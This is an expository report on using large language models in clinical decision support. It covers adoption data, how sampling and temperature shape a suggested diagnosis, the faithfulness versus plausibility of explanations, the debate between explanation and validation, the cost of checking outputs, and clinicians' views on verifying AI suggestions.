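# Explaining and checking language-model predictions in clinical decision support

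## Clinical decision support, language models and the terms used here

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or suggestions about diagnosis, treatment or risk. For most of its history, this software has used rules and scores that a clinician could read line by line. In the past few years, hospitals and individual clinicians have also begun using large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. These models can take a patient's notes without reformatting and return a suggested diagnosis, an answer with references or an alert. The clinician is still responsible for checking the output and making the decision. A model can readily generate reasons, sources and a statement of confidence, but researchers disagree about how far any of these shows that the output is right for the patient.

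### From written rules to free text

*An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes the traditional design, in which software matches one patient's characteristics to a computerised knowledge base and presents an assessment or recommendation. The clinician then combines this with what she already knows. The well-known early examples, MYCIN and CASNET, date from the 1970s. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) trace the development from these rule-based "expert systems" through Bayesian models and neural networks to today's language models.

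Most current decision support still consists of rule-based alerts, according to *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education*. A typical rule might show a warning when a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin is prescribed an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* describes how clinicians and developers work together to turn clinical knowledge into rules, evaluate them and then validate them in clinical settings, with several rounds of revision at each stage. This process is slow and takes clinicians' time away from patients, but anyone can later look up why a warning appeared. The usual complaints about rule-based alerts are that they lack specificity, come at the wrong moment and use too little of the clinical context.

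A rule also needs its inputs in coded form, such as a drug name or a laboratory value, but much of the important information about a patient is recorded in free text. Language models can process this text. *A roadmap for medical large language models* identifies this ability as the difference from earlier systems and lists triage, diagnostic reasoning and sorting patients by risk as likely uses. For example, OpenEvidence, an American product for clinicians, retrieves and summarises medical literature, drafts a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the findings) and suggests tests or treatments from a free-text description of the case.

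### How widely clinicians use language models

The most detailed figures come from OpenEvidence's logs, in a study that *JAMA* published on 15 October 2026. It covered queries from 952,008 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners over two and a half years. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of the queries; diagnosis made up 13.9%, and treatment and management much more. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* adds that average monthly queries per active user rose from 18 to 39.5, and that about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. This makes checking harder, because clinicians have less knowledge to compare an answer with when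 the question is outside their own field.

Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data but did not fund the research. Query logs record what clinicians asked, but not whether the answers were right or what happened to the patients. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) address accuracy in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They point out that most evaluations have used hypothetical or exam-style questions, whereas theirs uses 620 queries that physicians in 30 specialties submitted to OpenEvidence.

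Surveys give broader but less precise evidence. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians use at least one AI application in their practice, and 9% are unsure what their practice offers. The survey's headline figure of 81% combines the two groups. It covers all types of AI, including software for billing codes and visit notes. Among the uses closest to decision support, 39% of physicians reported using AI to summarize research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 17% reported using it for assistive diagnosis, up from 12%.

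OpenEvidence received more than 42 million queries in September 2026, and Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, has arranged to place it inside the electronic record, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026). These developments don't carry over directly to Europe, because the company withdrew from the European Union and the United Kingdom in 2026, citing the EU's AI Act (Avvenire, *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence*, 2026). OpenEvidence's logs also don't cover the general-purpose chatbots that many doctors use instead. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* draws on a survey in which 83% of physicians named ChatGPT and 36% named OpenEvidence. Sostav's *75% врачей в России используют ИИ в работе* reports a Russian panel survey of 650 doctors, 34% of whom used AI to help draw up lists of possible diagnoses. Both surveys are market research and deserve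 some caution, though they are consistent with the American data.

### How a model turns notes into a suggested diagnosis

A hypothetical 72-year-old woman has been breathless for three days. Her left calf is swollen and tender, her heart rate is 112, and she had a hip operation a month ago. A doctor pastes her notes into a language model and asks for the most likely diagnosis.

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *LitSumm* gives a rule of thumb that a token averages about three quarters of a word, so 3,000 words of notes make roughly 4,000 tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and tokens with related meanings get vectors that lie close together. The model then passes the vectors through many layers of calculation. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adjusts each token's vector based on the tokens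 around it. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* gives the example of "bank", which gets a different vector near "fisherman" than near "customer". Similarly, "calf" near "swollen" and "tender" gets a vector that reflects its meaning as part of the leg.

After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Technical foundations of large language models* illustrates this step with an unfinished sentence about where the heart beats. For the 72-year-old woman, suppose that only three tokens have any real chance: "pulmonary" with 0.60, "heart" with 0.25 and "pneumonia" with 0.15. The software draws one of them according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. After "pulmonary", the next token will probably be "embolism" (a clot in the lung), though it could be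 "oedema" (fluid in the lung). This continues until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the chance of "pulmonary" rises from 0.60 to about 0.81, and at T = 2 it falls to about 0.47, while "pneumonia" rises from 0.15 to 0.23. As T approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely token. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* explains that, in a differential diagnosis, a low temperature may favour the most common diagnoses and miss a rare one, while a high temperature brings in rarer candidates along with implausible ones. Because the draw is random, two doctors who paste in the same notes can also get different answers.

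The 0.60 in this example is the probability of a piece of text, not the probability that the woman has a clot in her lung, although the two may correlate if the training text was informative enough. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* does not claim that language models have causal models of disease in the human sense. Commercial systems still generate the answer token by token, but they add further stages. Developers train the model again on human preferences, many models write out a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) before the answer, and tools such as OpenEvidence first search the literature and insert the passages they find before the question.

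### Why no list of weighted reasons comes out

A hospital might instead use a points-based risk score for a clot in the lung, which gives 3 points for a swollen, tender calf, 2 for a heart rate above 100 and 1 for recent surgery, and recommends a scan at 4 points or more. The woman has all three, so she scores 6, and these findings are the only reasons for the recommendation. A doctor who finds that her calf has been swollen for years can subtract 3 points, and the score no longer recommends a scan.

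*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simple models, such as linear regression and small decision trees, from deep neural networks. A person can see directly how a simple model's input relates to its output, but needs a secondary method to explain what a deep neural network produces. In a language model, no single number stands for "heart rate above 100". A heart rate of 112 enters as one or more tokens, is mixed with the other tokens across many layers, and influences each token of the answer through billions of parameters that are also used for every other question. The calculation is deterministic until an output token is drawn at random, and an engineer could print out every step, but the printout would have no line for the heart-rate criterion that a clinician could strike out.

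One substitute is to estimate afterwards how much each input contributed to the output and give it a score, called an attribution. *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* lists several methods for doing this, of which Shapley additive explanations is among the most common. The other is to ask the model for its reasons. The prompt in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* instructed the model to give, for each diagnosis, the exact numbers or quotations from the patient data behind it. These answers can be useful because a doctor can look up a quoted number in the record. But the model generates its stated reasons by the same process as the diagnosis, and Atakishiyev and colleagues caution that the link between a model's written reasoning and its output remains unclear.

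### What a check compares each output with

A suggested diagnosis is a claim about one patient. The clinician compares it with the patient's record, her own examination findings, and the diagnosis she would have reached unaided. She also needs to ask what else could explain the findings, because a model can describe an embolism correctly in every detail even when the patient has heart failure instead.

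An answer with citations makes a general claim, for instance that a certain anticoagulant is safe in moderate kidney disease. Checking the claim against the cited source means confirming that the source exists, that it supports the sentence citing it, and that its findings apply to the patient. Provenance is a link from a statement to the passage, note or result it is based on. It helps the reader find the passage faster, but the reader still has to read it. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), on the Swiss site iamedicale.org, the *JAMA* editorial on the OpenEvidence study made much the same point, that a reference does not guarantee that the tool has interpreted it correctly or that it fits the patient.

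A flag is an alert that a patient, result or note departs from what is expected and needs attention. It is a weaker claim than a diagnosis, and *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* lists alerting and diagnosing as separate levels of support. To check a flag, the clinician looks at the result or note that triggered it, compares it with the patient's earlier values, and considers whether it has a harmless cause. A hospital has to track flags across many patients to learn whether they are worth answering.

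The table shows such a count for 1,000 invented patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are true cases, here 40 of 200, or 20%. A vendor can truthfully advertise the 80% even though four out of five flags a nurse answers are false alarms. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the same software ran on a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, with the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms among patients without sepsis. It would flag 8 of the 10 along with about 167 others, and the positive predictive value would drop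 below 5%.

### Transparency, explanation and the clinician's own check

Authors in this field use "interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. This report separates transparency from explanation because a hospital can have either without the other. Transparency means disclosing the data, intended use, tested performance and limits of the system as a whole. For example, a document might state that the developers tested a sepsis alert only on adults, which is important for a paediatrician to know. An explanation is an account of why the system gave a particular output for a particular patient, such as "flagged because lactate doubled in six hours".

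An explanation is plausible if a clinician finds it convincing, whether or not it is true of the model. It is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the output. Suppose the notes on the breathless woman include a line from her family doctor, "I suspect an embolism". The model suggests embolism and cites her calf and heart rate, reasons any doctor would accept. If deleting the family doctor's line changes the answer, but deleting the calf and heart rate does not, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Researchers test models with deletions of roughly this sort. A faithful explanation would have shown the hospital doctor that the model's answer relied on a colleague's suspicion. Faithfulness is also separate from correctness, since the woman may have an embolism even if the explanation is unfaithful.

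Verification is the clinician's own check that an output is right for this patient, against the record, a source or independent reasoning. A doctor verifies the suggested embolism by looking for a scan in the record or working through the alternatives herself. (American regulators ask a related question, whether a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation.) Reading the model's explanation and finding it sensible is not verification in this sense. Rahdari and colleagues watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases and found that they tended to scan a model's output, pick out a single cue that confirmed their view, and move on. The sample is small, but this habit would leave most wrong suggestions uncorrected whenever the clinician shared the error.

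Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026), which draws heavily on research in medicine, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. A doctor commits an error of commission if she starts treatment for embolism on the model's suggestion although yesterday's scan in the record was clear. A clinician makes an error of omission by doing nothing because the software raised no alert, which could happen with any of the 10 patients in the table whose sepsis was not flagged. Omissions are harder to study because there is no suggestion on the screen to accept or reject.

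Distrusting every flag also does harm, because a doctor who ignores them all will miss the 40 true cases. Appropriate reliance means following a suggestion when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure it only if they know which suggestions were wrong, so how often clinicians agree with the software is, on its own, a poor measure of it.

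## Arguments over whether individual predictions should be explained

A clinician who wants to tell a wrong suggestion from a right one might first ask the system for its reasons. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists have argued for years about whether developers should have to supply them for every patient. Most had risk scores and image classifiers in mind, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a model that writes free text.

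### Reasons for the person who answers for the decision

Arguments for explaining each prediction usually start from the doctor's responsibility. A doctor who prescribes an anticoagulant is accountable to the patient, to colleagues and possibly to a court, even if software suggested the drug. If a specialist had suggested it, she could have asked him which findings mattered most and whether he had considered heart failure. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that physicians should likewise be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to a software output, so that they can better evaluate the conclusion. It adds that possible liability affects how physicians behave, and that patients need a real exchange of information with their doctor to make an informed choice.

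Most explanations available for complex models are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) accept that these explanations may not replicate the model's reasoning. They argue that approximate explanations can still improve users' functional understanding (roughly, their grasp of how the system behaves), increase the combined accuracy of clinician and system, and help users justify decisions they made with the system's advice.

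The claim about justification is the most doubtful of these. A doctor who repeats an unfaithful explanation to a patient gives a reason that may not have affected the model's output. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that explanations rest on correlations, which clinicians may mistake for causes. It also reports the view that clinicians care more about getting information from a trustworthy source than about how the source produced it. Doctors trust a laboratory analyser's calibration without asking why it reported a potassium of 6.1, and they repeat the test if the number looks odd. A doctor owes the patient a good reason for the treatment, and she may find one in the patient's record without the model's help.

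How much an explanation matters also depends on whether a person or the system acts on the prediction. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against autonomous black boxes (systems that act alone and whose workings people can't follow), but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

### Validation in place of explanations

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current methods can explain decisions for individual patients in a way that builds trust among staff, gives insight into how the system decides or reduces bias, as their supporters hope. They want hospitals to rely instead on rigorous validation, which means testing the system on many patients whose outcomes are known.

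One objection to explaining individual predictions is that clinicians still have to guess what the explanation means. Suppose software classifies a chest X-ray as pneumonia and highlights part of the left lung. The highlight marks a region that influenced the output, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to the shadow that a radiologist sees there or to something irrelevant in the same place. The radiologist has to guess, and it is easy to assume that the model responded to the shadow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an extreme example, a picture of a dog in which the highlights for "Siberian husky" look essentially the same as those for "transverse flute".

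These sceptics still see a use for explanations outside patient care. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends them for auditing and monitoring, to find a system's flaws and biases. A legal duty to explain each output, however, would mean adding post hoc methods to black-box devices. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* cautions against those methods and points out that many of the AI devices American regulators have cleared are black boxes.

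The history of medicine also supports this position, because it shows that trial results are stronger evidence than a convincing account of why a treatment should work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. But surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.

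Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since a hospital can demand both. They also think the X-ray problem mostly disappears with health records, because a glucose value has meaning on its own, unlike a single pixel. A clinician who sees that the system has treated a worrying result as harmless has a definite reason to distrust it for that patient. In response to the comparison with drugs, they say medicine already expects users of complex tools to know something about how those tools work, which is why only specialists operate radiography machines. Developers can also use explanations to discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.

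The point about records only partly applies to language models. A clinician can check what the words in a note mean, but she would still need to know that the highlighted words influenced the answer. Validation is also harder. A hospital can test an embolism score against a few thousand scans, but a chat model takes questions on any subject, so good average accuracy on the tested questions is weak evidence about the next one. Even knowing that the model is right exactly 95% of the time wouldn't help a doctor find the wrong suggestions. In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) conclude that explanation and validation both have limits, and that it is unclear whether either addresses the worries of the professionals who use these systems.

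### Models that people can read directly

Rudin agrees that post hoc explanations are unreliable, but concludes that developers should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and build models that people can understand. Her main argument is that an explanation that matched the original model in every case would be equivalent to it, so the hospital wouldn't need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, a clinician can't tell whether a particular patient is among the other 10%.

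Rudin calls the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its readability a myth, at least for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful variables such as age or blood pressure. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Her team improved performance much more by reading the results, finding faults in the data and correcting them.

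Nor do people have to design readable models by hand. An algorithm can search for the model that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

Size could be the number of items in a points score, and λ is the accuracy the designer would give up to have one fewer item. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm includes heart rate only if doing so reduces misclassification by at least one percentage point. One algorithm of this type produced three if-then rules for predicting whether a defendant in a Florida county would be arrested again. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors.

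Rudin tentatively proposes banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable model is at the same task.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that a readable model still gives the user a single recommendation and leaves her to work out the alternatives. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats opacity as a problem only to the extent that it makes it harder for models to work beyond their training data or for clinicians and machines to make good decisions together. By that standard, readability matters only if it improves results.

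Rudin's argument is hard to apply to language models, mainly because her evidence comes mostly from structured data. No short points score can answer free-text questions about whatever disease a physician asks about. Her mandate would rule out using a chat model to decide whether the breathless 72-year-old woman needs a scan if a points score worked as well, but it would still allow one for most of the questions that physicians type into it.

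### Whether a chat model can offer editable factors

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, have a different account of why a simple score is explainable. What matters to them is that staff can change one factor and know in advance what will happen. They imagine an urgent-care clinic that decides whether to send patients with chest pain for a same-day cardiology review. Each item in its score is 0 or 1:

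score = 1.0 × (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 × (raised troponin) + 0.5 × (age over 65) − 1.0 × (clear non-cardiac cause)

The clinic fast-tracks anyone who scores 2 or more. A nurse enters an abnormal ECG and an age over 65 while the result for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is still pending. The score is 1.5, so the patient waits. When the troponin comes back raised, the nurse changes that field to 1, the score rises to 2.5, and the clinic fast-tracks the patient. If a physician asks why, the abnormal ECG and raised troponin are a complete answer.

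The clinic then adds a chat model, which recommends fast-tracking and gives sensible reasons. When the physician asks what would happen if only the troponin changed to normal, the model replies that this depends on the overall picture. Pafla and colleagues invented this exchange as an illustration, but the difference it describes is real. When the facts change, the model's answer need not be consistent with the reasons it has just given.

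A doctor can edit what she pastes into a chat model, ask again and see whether the answer changes, but she can't predict the change beforehand. The answer might also have changed without the edit, because the software draws each token at random. Suppose she runs each version ten times and gets "fast-track" seven times with raised troponin and four times with normal troponin. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. More runs would show whether the edit matters for this patient and this wording, but no one in a clinic has time for them. A temperature near zero removes most of the randomness, but she still can't predict what an edit will do.

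Asking the model to state a rule beforehand doesn't solve the problem either, since it may not follow that rule. A more promising design restricts the model to filling in the fields of a clinical score. It would read the notes and propose "abnormal ECG: yes, troponin: pending, age over 65: yes", each with a link to the relevant entry, and an ordinary program would add up the points. The nurse could correct a field and foresee the result. Pafla and colleagues criticize open-ended chat but consider systems with explicit, editable intermediate steps promising. The recommendation would come from the score, which is close to what Rudin wants, but the clinic would have recommendations only for questions that have a tested score.

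### Explanations that let the user check the answer

A nurse who can predict a model's score still does not know whether the patient's heart is in danger. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that, for a single decision, an explanation is useful only to the extent that it helps the user verify the answer. In their example, if software reports only that a maze has a route to the exit, a person must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If the software also draws the route, she can check it in seconds and has to solve the maze herself only when the route runs through a wall.

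Explanations that let a person check a system's answers can make even a poor system useful. Fok and Weld imagine an image-labelling task in which the software is right 10% of the time and a person is right 80% of the time. If the explanations let her see immediately whether the software is right, she accepts its correct answers and labels the other images herself. Together they are right in 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 82% of cases. This is only slightly better than the person alone, and it assumes that checking takes no time and never fails.

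Most explanations, unlike a drawn route, don't let the reader confirm the answer. Software might wrongly classify a disappointed film review as positive and highlight its opening praise for the special effects. The praise is in the review, but it doesn't establish that the review is positive overall. By contrast, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm does settle where he was born. For the breathless woman, a quoted scan report that describes a clot in the lung similarly settles whether she has one. Her swollen calf, fast pulse and recent operation don't, because all three could be true if she had heart failure instead.

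If Fok and Weld are right, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than much research on explanations assumes. A doctor who opens the scan report can confirm the clot even if the model relied on the family doctor's suspicion. Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 experimental results. People and software together clearly outperformed either alone in five of them, and all five involved explanations that allowed a check. But Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as checkable, which makes the pattern weaker evidence.

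The best reply is that decisions are rarely isolated, and Fok and Weld concede that faithful explanations may help a user learn how a system behaves over time. A doctor who notices over twenty cases that the model relies on colleagues' suspicions can allow for this in the next one. Some predictions, such as whether a patient will be back in hospital next month, also can't be verified when they are made. And checks often work in only one direction. A maze may still have an exit when the drawn route hits a wall, and a diagnosis may still be right when the quotation given for it is mistaken.

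Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. Drawing the route to one exit is little help, because the person needs to compare all three. A differential diagnosis likewise requires comparing several possible conditions.

### Evidence for and against the clinician's own diagnosis

Miller wants decision support to help with this comparison. He describes two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says what the right decision is and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise, and rarely offers an opinion. Miller thinks current systems resemble Bluster, and he calls a system modelled on Prudence "evaluative AI".

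Miller's prototype covers seven categories of skin lesion. It sets aside the unlikely ones and highlights three, without ranking them. The doctor picks one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The screen lists the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against. She can then do the same for melanoma. Miller argues that this fits how experts think. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it did better than those who fixated on their first idea and those who kept every option open.

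When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster, but the audience didn't have to make any decisions with Prudence's help. Miller warns that clinicians who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when there is time to explore. In an early test of the approach, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than when they were given recommendations, but rejected good advice slightly more often.

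The prototype also makes a judgement before the doctor sees its output, by leaving out four of the seven categories. If one of those is the right diagnosis, she may never ask about it. If a language model writes the evidence, someone also has to check each claim for or against a diagnosis.

### What a check costs and what it catches

A check takes time that a clinician could spend on another patient. Suppose that a suggestion is wrong with probability p, that a check catches a share d of the wrong ones, and that each error caught averts harm worth H minutes of her time. (Putting harm into minutes is crude, but it allows a comparison.) A check that takes c minutes pays if

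p × d × H > c

Checking can be worthwhile in this sense without saving any work. If the clinician would need t minutes to solve the case herself, and has to do so whenever she finds an error, checking takes c + p × d × t minutes on average. The software saves her time only if this is less than t, so a three-minute check saves no time on a question she could answer in three minutes.

The figures here and in the table are hypothetical. A clinician receives 30 suggestions in a shift, of which 5% are wrong, and spends 3 minutes checking each one. She catches 60% of the errors, so she spends 90 minutes to catch 0.9 of the 1.5 errors, or 100 minutes per error caught. The table varies only the error rate.

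| Suggestions that are wrong | Errors per shift | Errors caught | Errors missed | Minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 25 |
| 10% | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 50 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 500 |

With a more accurate system, the clinician finds fewer errors in the same 90 minutes of checking. At a 1% error rate, she catches one about every five or six shifts. She may reasonably start to check less carefully, and if her catch rate falls to 30%, she spends 1,000 minutes checking for each error she catches. Patients are still better off with the more accurate system. Even with no checking, 0.3 errors a shift get through, half as many as remain after 90 minutes of checking at the 5% rate.

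Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose that she wrongly rejects one in every 100 correct suggestions. At the 5% error rate, her checks add about 0.29 errors a shift and remove 0.9, so they are worthwhile. At the 1% rate, they add about 0.30 and remove only 0.18, so she would do better to accept every suggestion if all errors are equally harmful. Fok and Weld make a similar point with the extreme case of a person who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 99.999% of the time. Relying on the system is sensible even in the rare case where it is wrong. They therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether the user follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right, rather than by how each case turns out.

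By the same arithmetic, an explanation is worth reading only if it reduces the average time spent per error caught. At the 5% error rate, a link that takes the clinician straight to the scan report might cut a check from 3 minutes to 1, and the average time per error caught from 100 minutes to about 33. A persuasive paragraph that adds half a minute of reading to the 3-minute check and lowers her catch rate from 60% to 40% would raise that average to 175 minutes.

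She also doesn't have to check everything equally. At the 5% rate, a check is worthwhile only when an error would do more than 100 minutes' worth of harm. An unnecessary repeat blood count probably does less harm than that. Wrongly suggesting an anticoagulant for a woman who had a hip operation a month ago could cause a fatal bleed, so that suggestion would be worth checking even at the 1% rate, when the threshold rises to 500 minutes.

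## What clinicians say they need in order to check a suggestion

Whether checking a suggestion is worth the time depends partly on what information the clinician has when she checks it. Researchers have asked doctors and nurses about this in small interview studies and a few large surveys. Some of these studies cover alerts from older kinds of prediction model, and others cover chatbots that doctors already use.

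### Reasons for an alert in intensive care

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units between February and July 2024. Eleven had used decision support, none of it AI-based, and the other three worked with paper charts. Each interview ended with a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's early-warning score.

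The researchers showed the participants alerts for two real patients, both correct. For each alert, two attribution methods listed the three factors that contributed most. For the first patient, one method put the vital sign that set off the alarm at the top, and the other left it out. For the second, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. (Such methods can disagree because each approximates the model in its own way.)

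This did not trouble the participants much. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and one senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because staff had to find out what was wrong themselves. Twelve of the 14 saw an explanation as a reason to review the patient in light of everything else they knew.

That attitude makes sense for an alert, since the usual response is to go to the bedside, but less sense for a suggested diagnosis, where the next step may be a drug. The researchers also showed only correct alerts, whereas on a real ward nobody knows at the time which alerts are correct. We therefore can't tell from the interviews how the same people would react to a convincing explanation of a false alert.

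Participants valued explanations most when the patient or the decision was complex. One nurse saw little need for a detailed explanation of a bed move, but more need for one about a pneumonia that might be confused with chronic lung disease. Ten participants wanted data they could act on, such as trends in vital signs. One nurse saw little value in an alert that cites a long hospital stay, because staff already know that long stays raise the risk of complications.

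Participants also wanted explanations to be plausible, and twelve said that whether an explanation agreed with their own thinking affected their trust. Interviewees in *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* preferred to see the system's reasoning when it differed from their own assessment. One said they would have to work out how to disprove the AI if it were wrong. Neither preference helps when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake.

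Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most while a tool is new, and less once staff have seen it perform well. Eleven participants said their trust would depend on experience with the tool and its results. But none of them had used AI decision support, and the researchers didn't follow anyone over time, so the clinicians were predicting how they would react. The conclusion does fit *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study on software that reads electrocardiograms. Most clinicians in that study didn't particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its reading if it was highly accurate. One wanted "to know less" because staff were already overwhelmed. A few did want explanations, partly because these might reveal an algorithm's weaknesses.

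### How doctors check a chatbot's answer

Doctors who use language models have to check a much wider range of answers. Super, Bawa and Asan (2026) interviewed eight primary-care physicians in the Netherlands and seven in the United States between February and June 2025 for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*. All had used a language model in their practice, and five had a leading role or special expertise in IT, so the interviewees probably know more about these tools than most of their colleagues. Their uses included suggesting diagnoses in difficult cases and interpreting puzzling laboratory results.

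These physicians described checking an answer by gut feeling, rereading it, asking the model further questions and looking at its sources. One Dutch doctor used Perplexity, a chatbot that lists its sources, and became suspicious of an answer when it cited a site he considered unreliable. Another had no idea what was wrong with a very sick 60-year-old woman. The model suggested a rare systemic disease, which he looked up in his guidebook and found to be right.

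Only some of these checks bring in new information. Doctors who rely on gut feeling or rereading compare the answer with what they already know, and those who ask the model further questions compare its answer with more of its own output. A guidebook is independent of both the doctor's knowledge and the model's output, but it can't confirm that this patient has the disease.

*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 general-practice trainees in south-western Germany, conducted between March and June 2026. Fifteen of them used AI at least several times a week. Twelve compared its answers with guidelines or standard reference works, nine relied on their own knowledge, six looked at the sources the AI gave, and six questioned the AI about its answer. Four said they discarded the answer if a contradiction remained.

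Twelve trainees had seen a model produce false or contradictory information, including invented references. One of them said that to notice an error, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge." This makes checking difficult, because doctors have most reason to ask a chatbot when they lack that knowledge. Another trainee said that doctors in a hospital can call the senior physician, while those in general practice are on their own and more inclined to ask AI.

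A trainee who doesn't know the right dose of a drug can look it up in a guideline. But if the model has suggested the wrong disease, she may open the guideline for that disease, find that the proposed treatment matches it, and never read about the disease the patient has. To choose the right guideline, she needs some idea of what else could explain the symptoms.

Many trainees formed their own view first and then asked the model. This allows a fair comparison with the model's answer, provided that the question doesn't reveal the trainee's view. One trainee pointed out that a leading question tends to produce a confirming answer. Nine trainees described a false sense of security, in which the model's agreement reduced their doubts without making the diagnosis any more likely to be right.

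### Larger surveys

Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, surveyed 2,708 physicians in 14 Chinese provinces between May and September 2025. The physicians ranked five attributes of an AI system that prescribes drugs, starting from 1 (most important). Expediency, which includes fitting into the workflow and saving time, had an average rank of 1.9, and proven efficacy 2.0. Explainability came well behind at 3.5, just ahead of governance and transparency.

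Despite the low rank, these physicians cared how the system works. Of those surveyed, 47% said that it must explain its reasoning when it disagrees with the physician, 81% would need at least some technical details before deciding whether to adopt it, and 48% wanted developers to use data from patients like their own. The sampling was more careful than in most surveys of this kind, but three quarters of the respondents worked in top-tier hospitals, and 23% of the original participants dropped out or gave unusable answers.

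In the American Medical Association's survey of 1,692 physicians, 88% said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor them over time. But a majority rated 19 of the 21 listed factors as important, so these ratings are less informative about physicians' priorities than the Chinese survey's ranking, which required respondents to make trade-offs.

HLTH's *Elsevier Survey Reveals Growing Clinician AI Adoption Despite Trust and Training Gaps* (2025) reports that in a survey of 2,206 clinicians in 109 countries, 68% said automatic references would increase their trust in a clinical AI tool. Elsevier publishes medical journals and reference works, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

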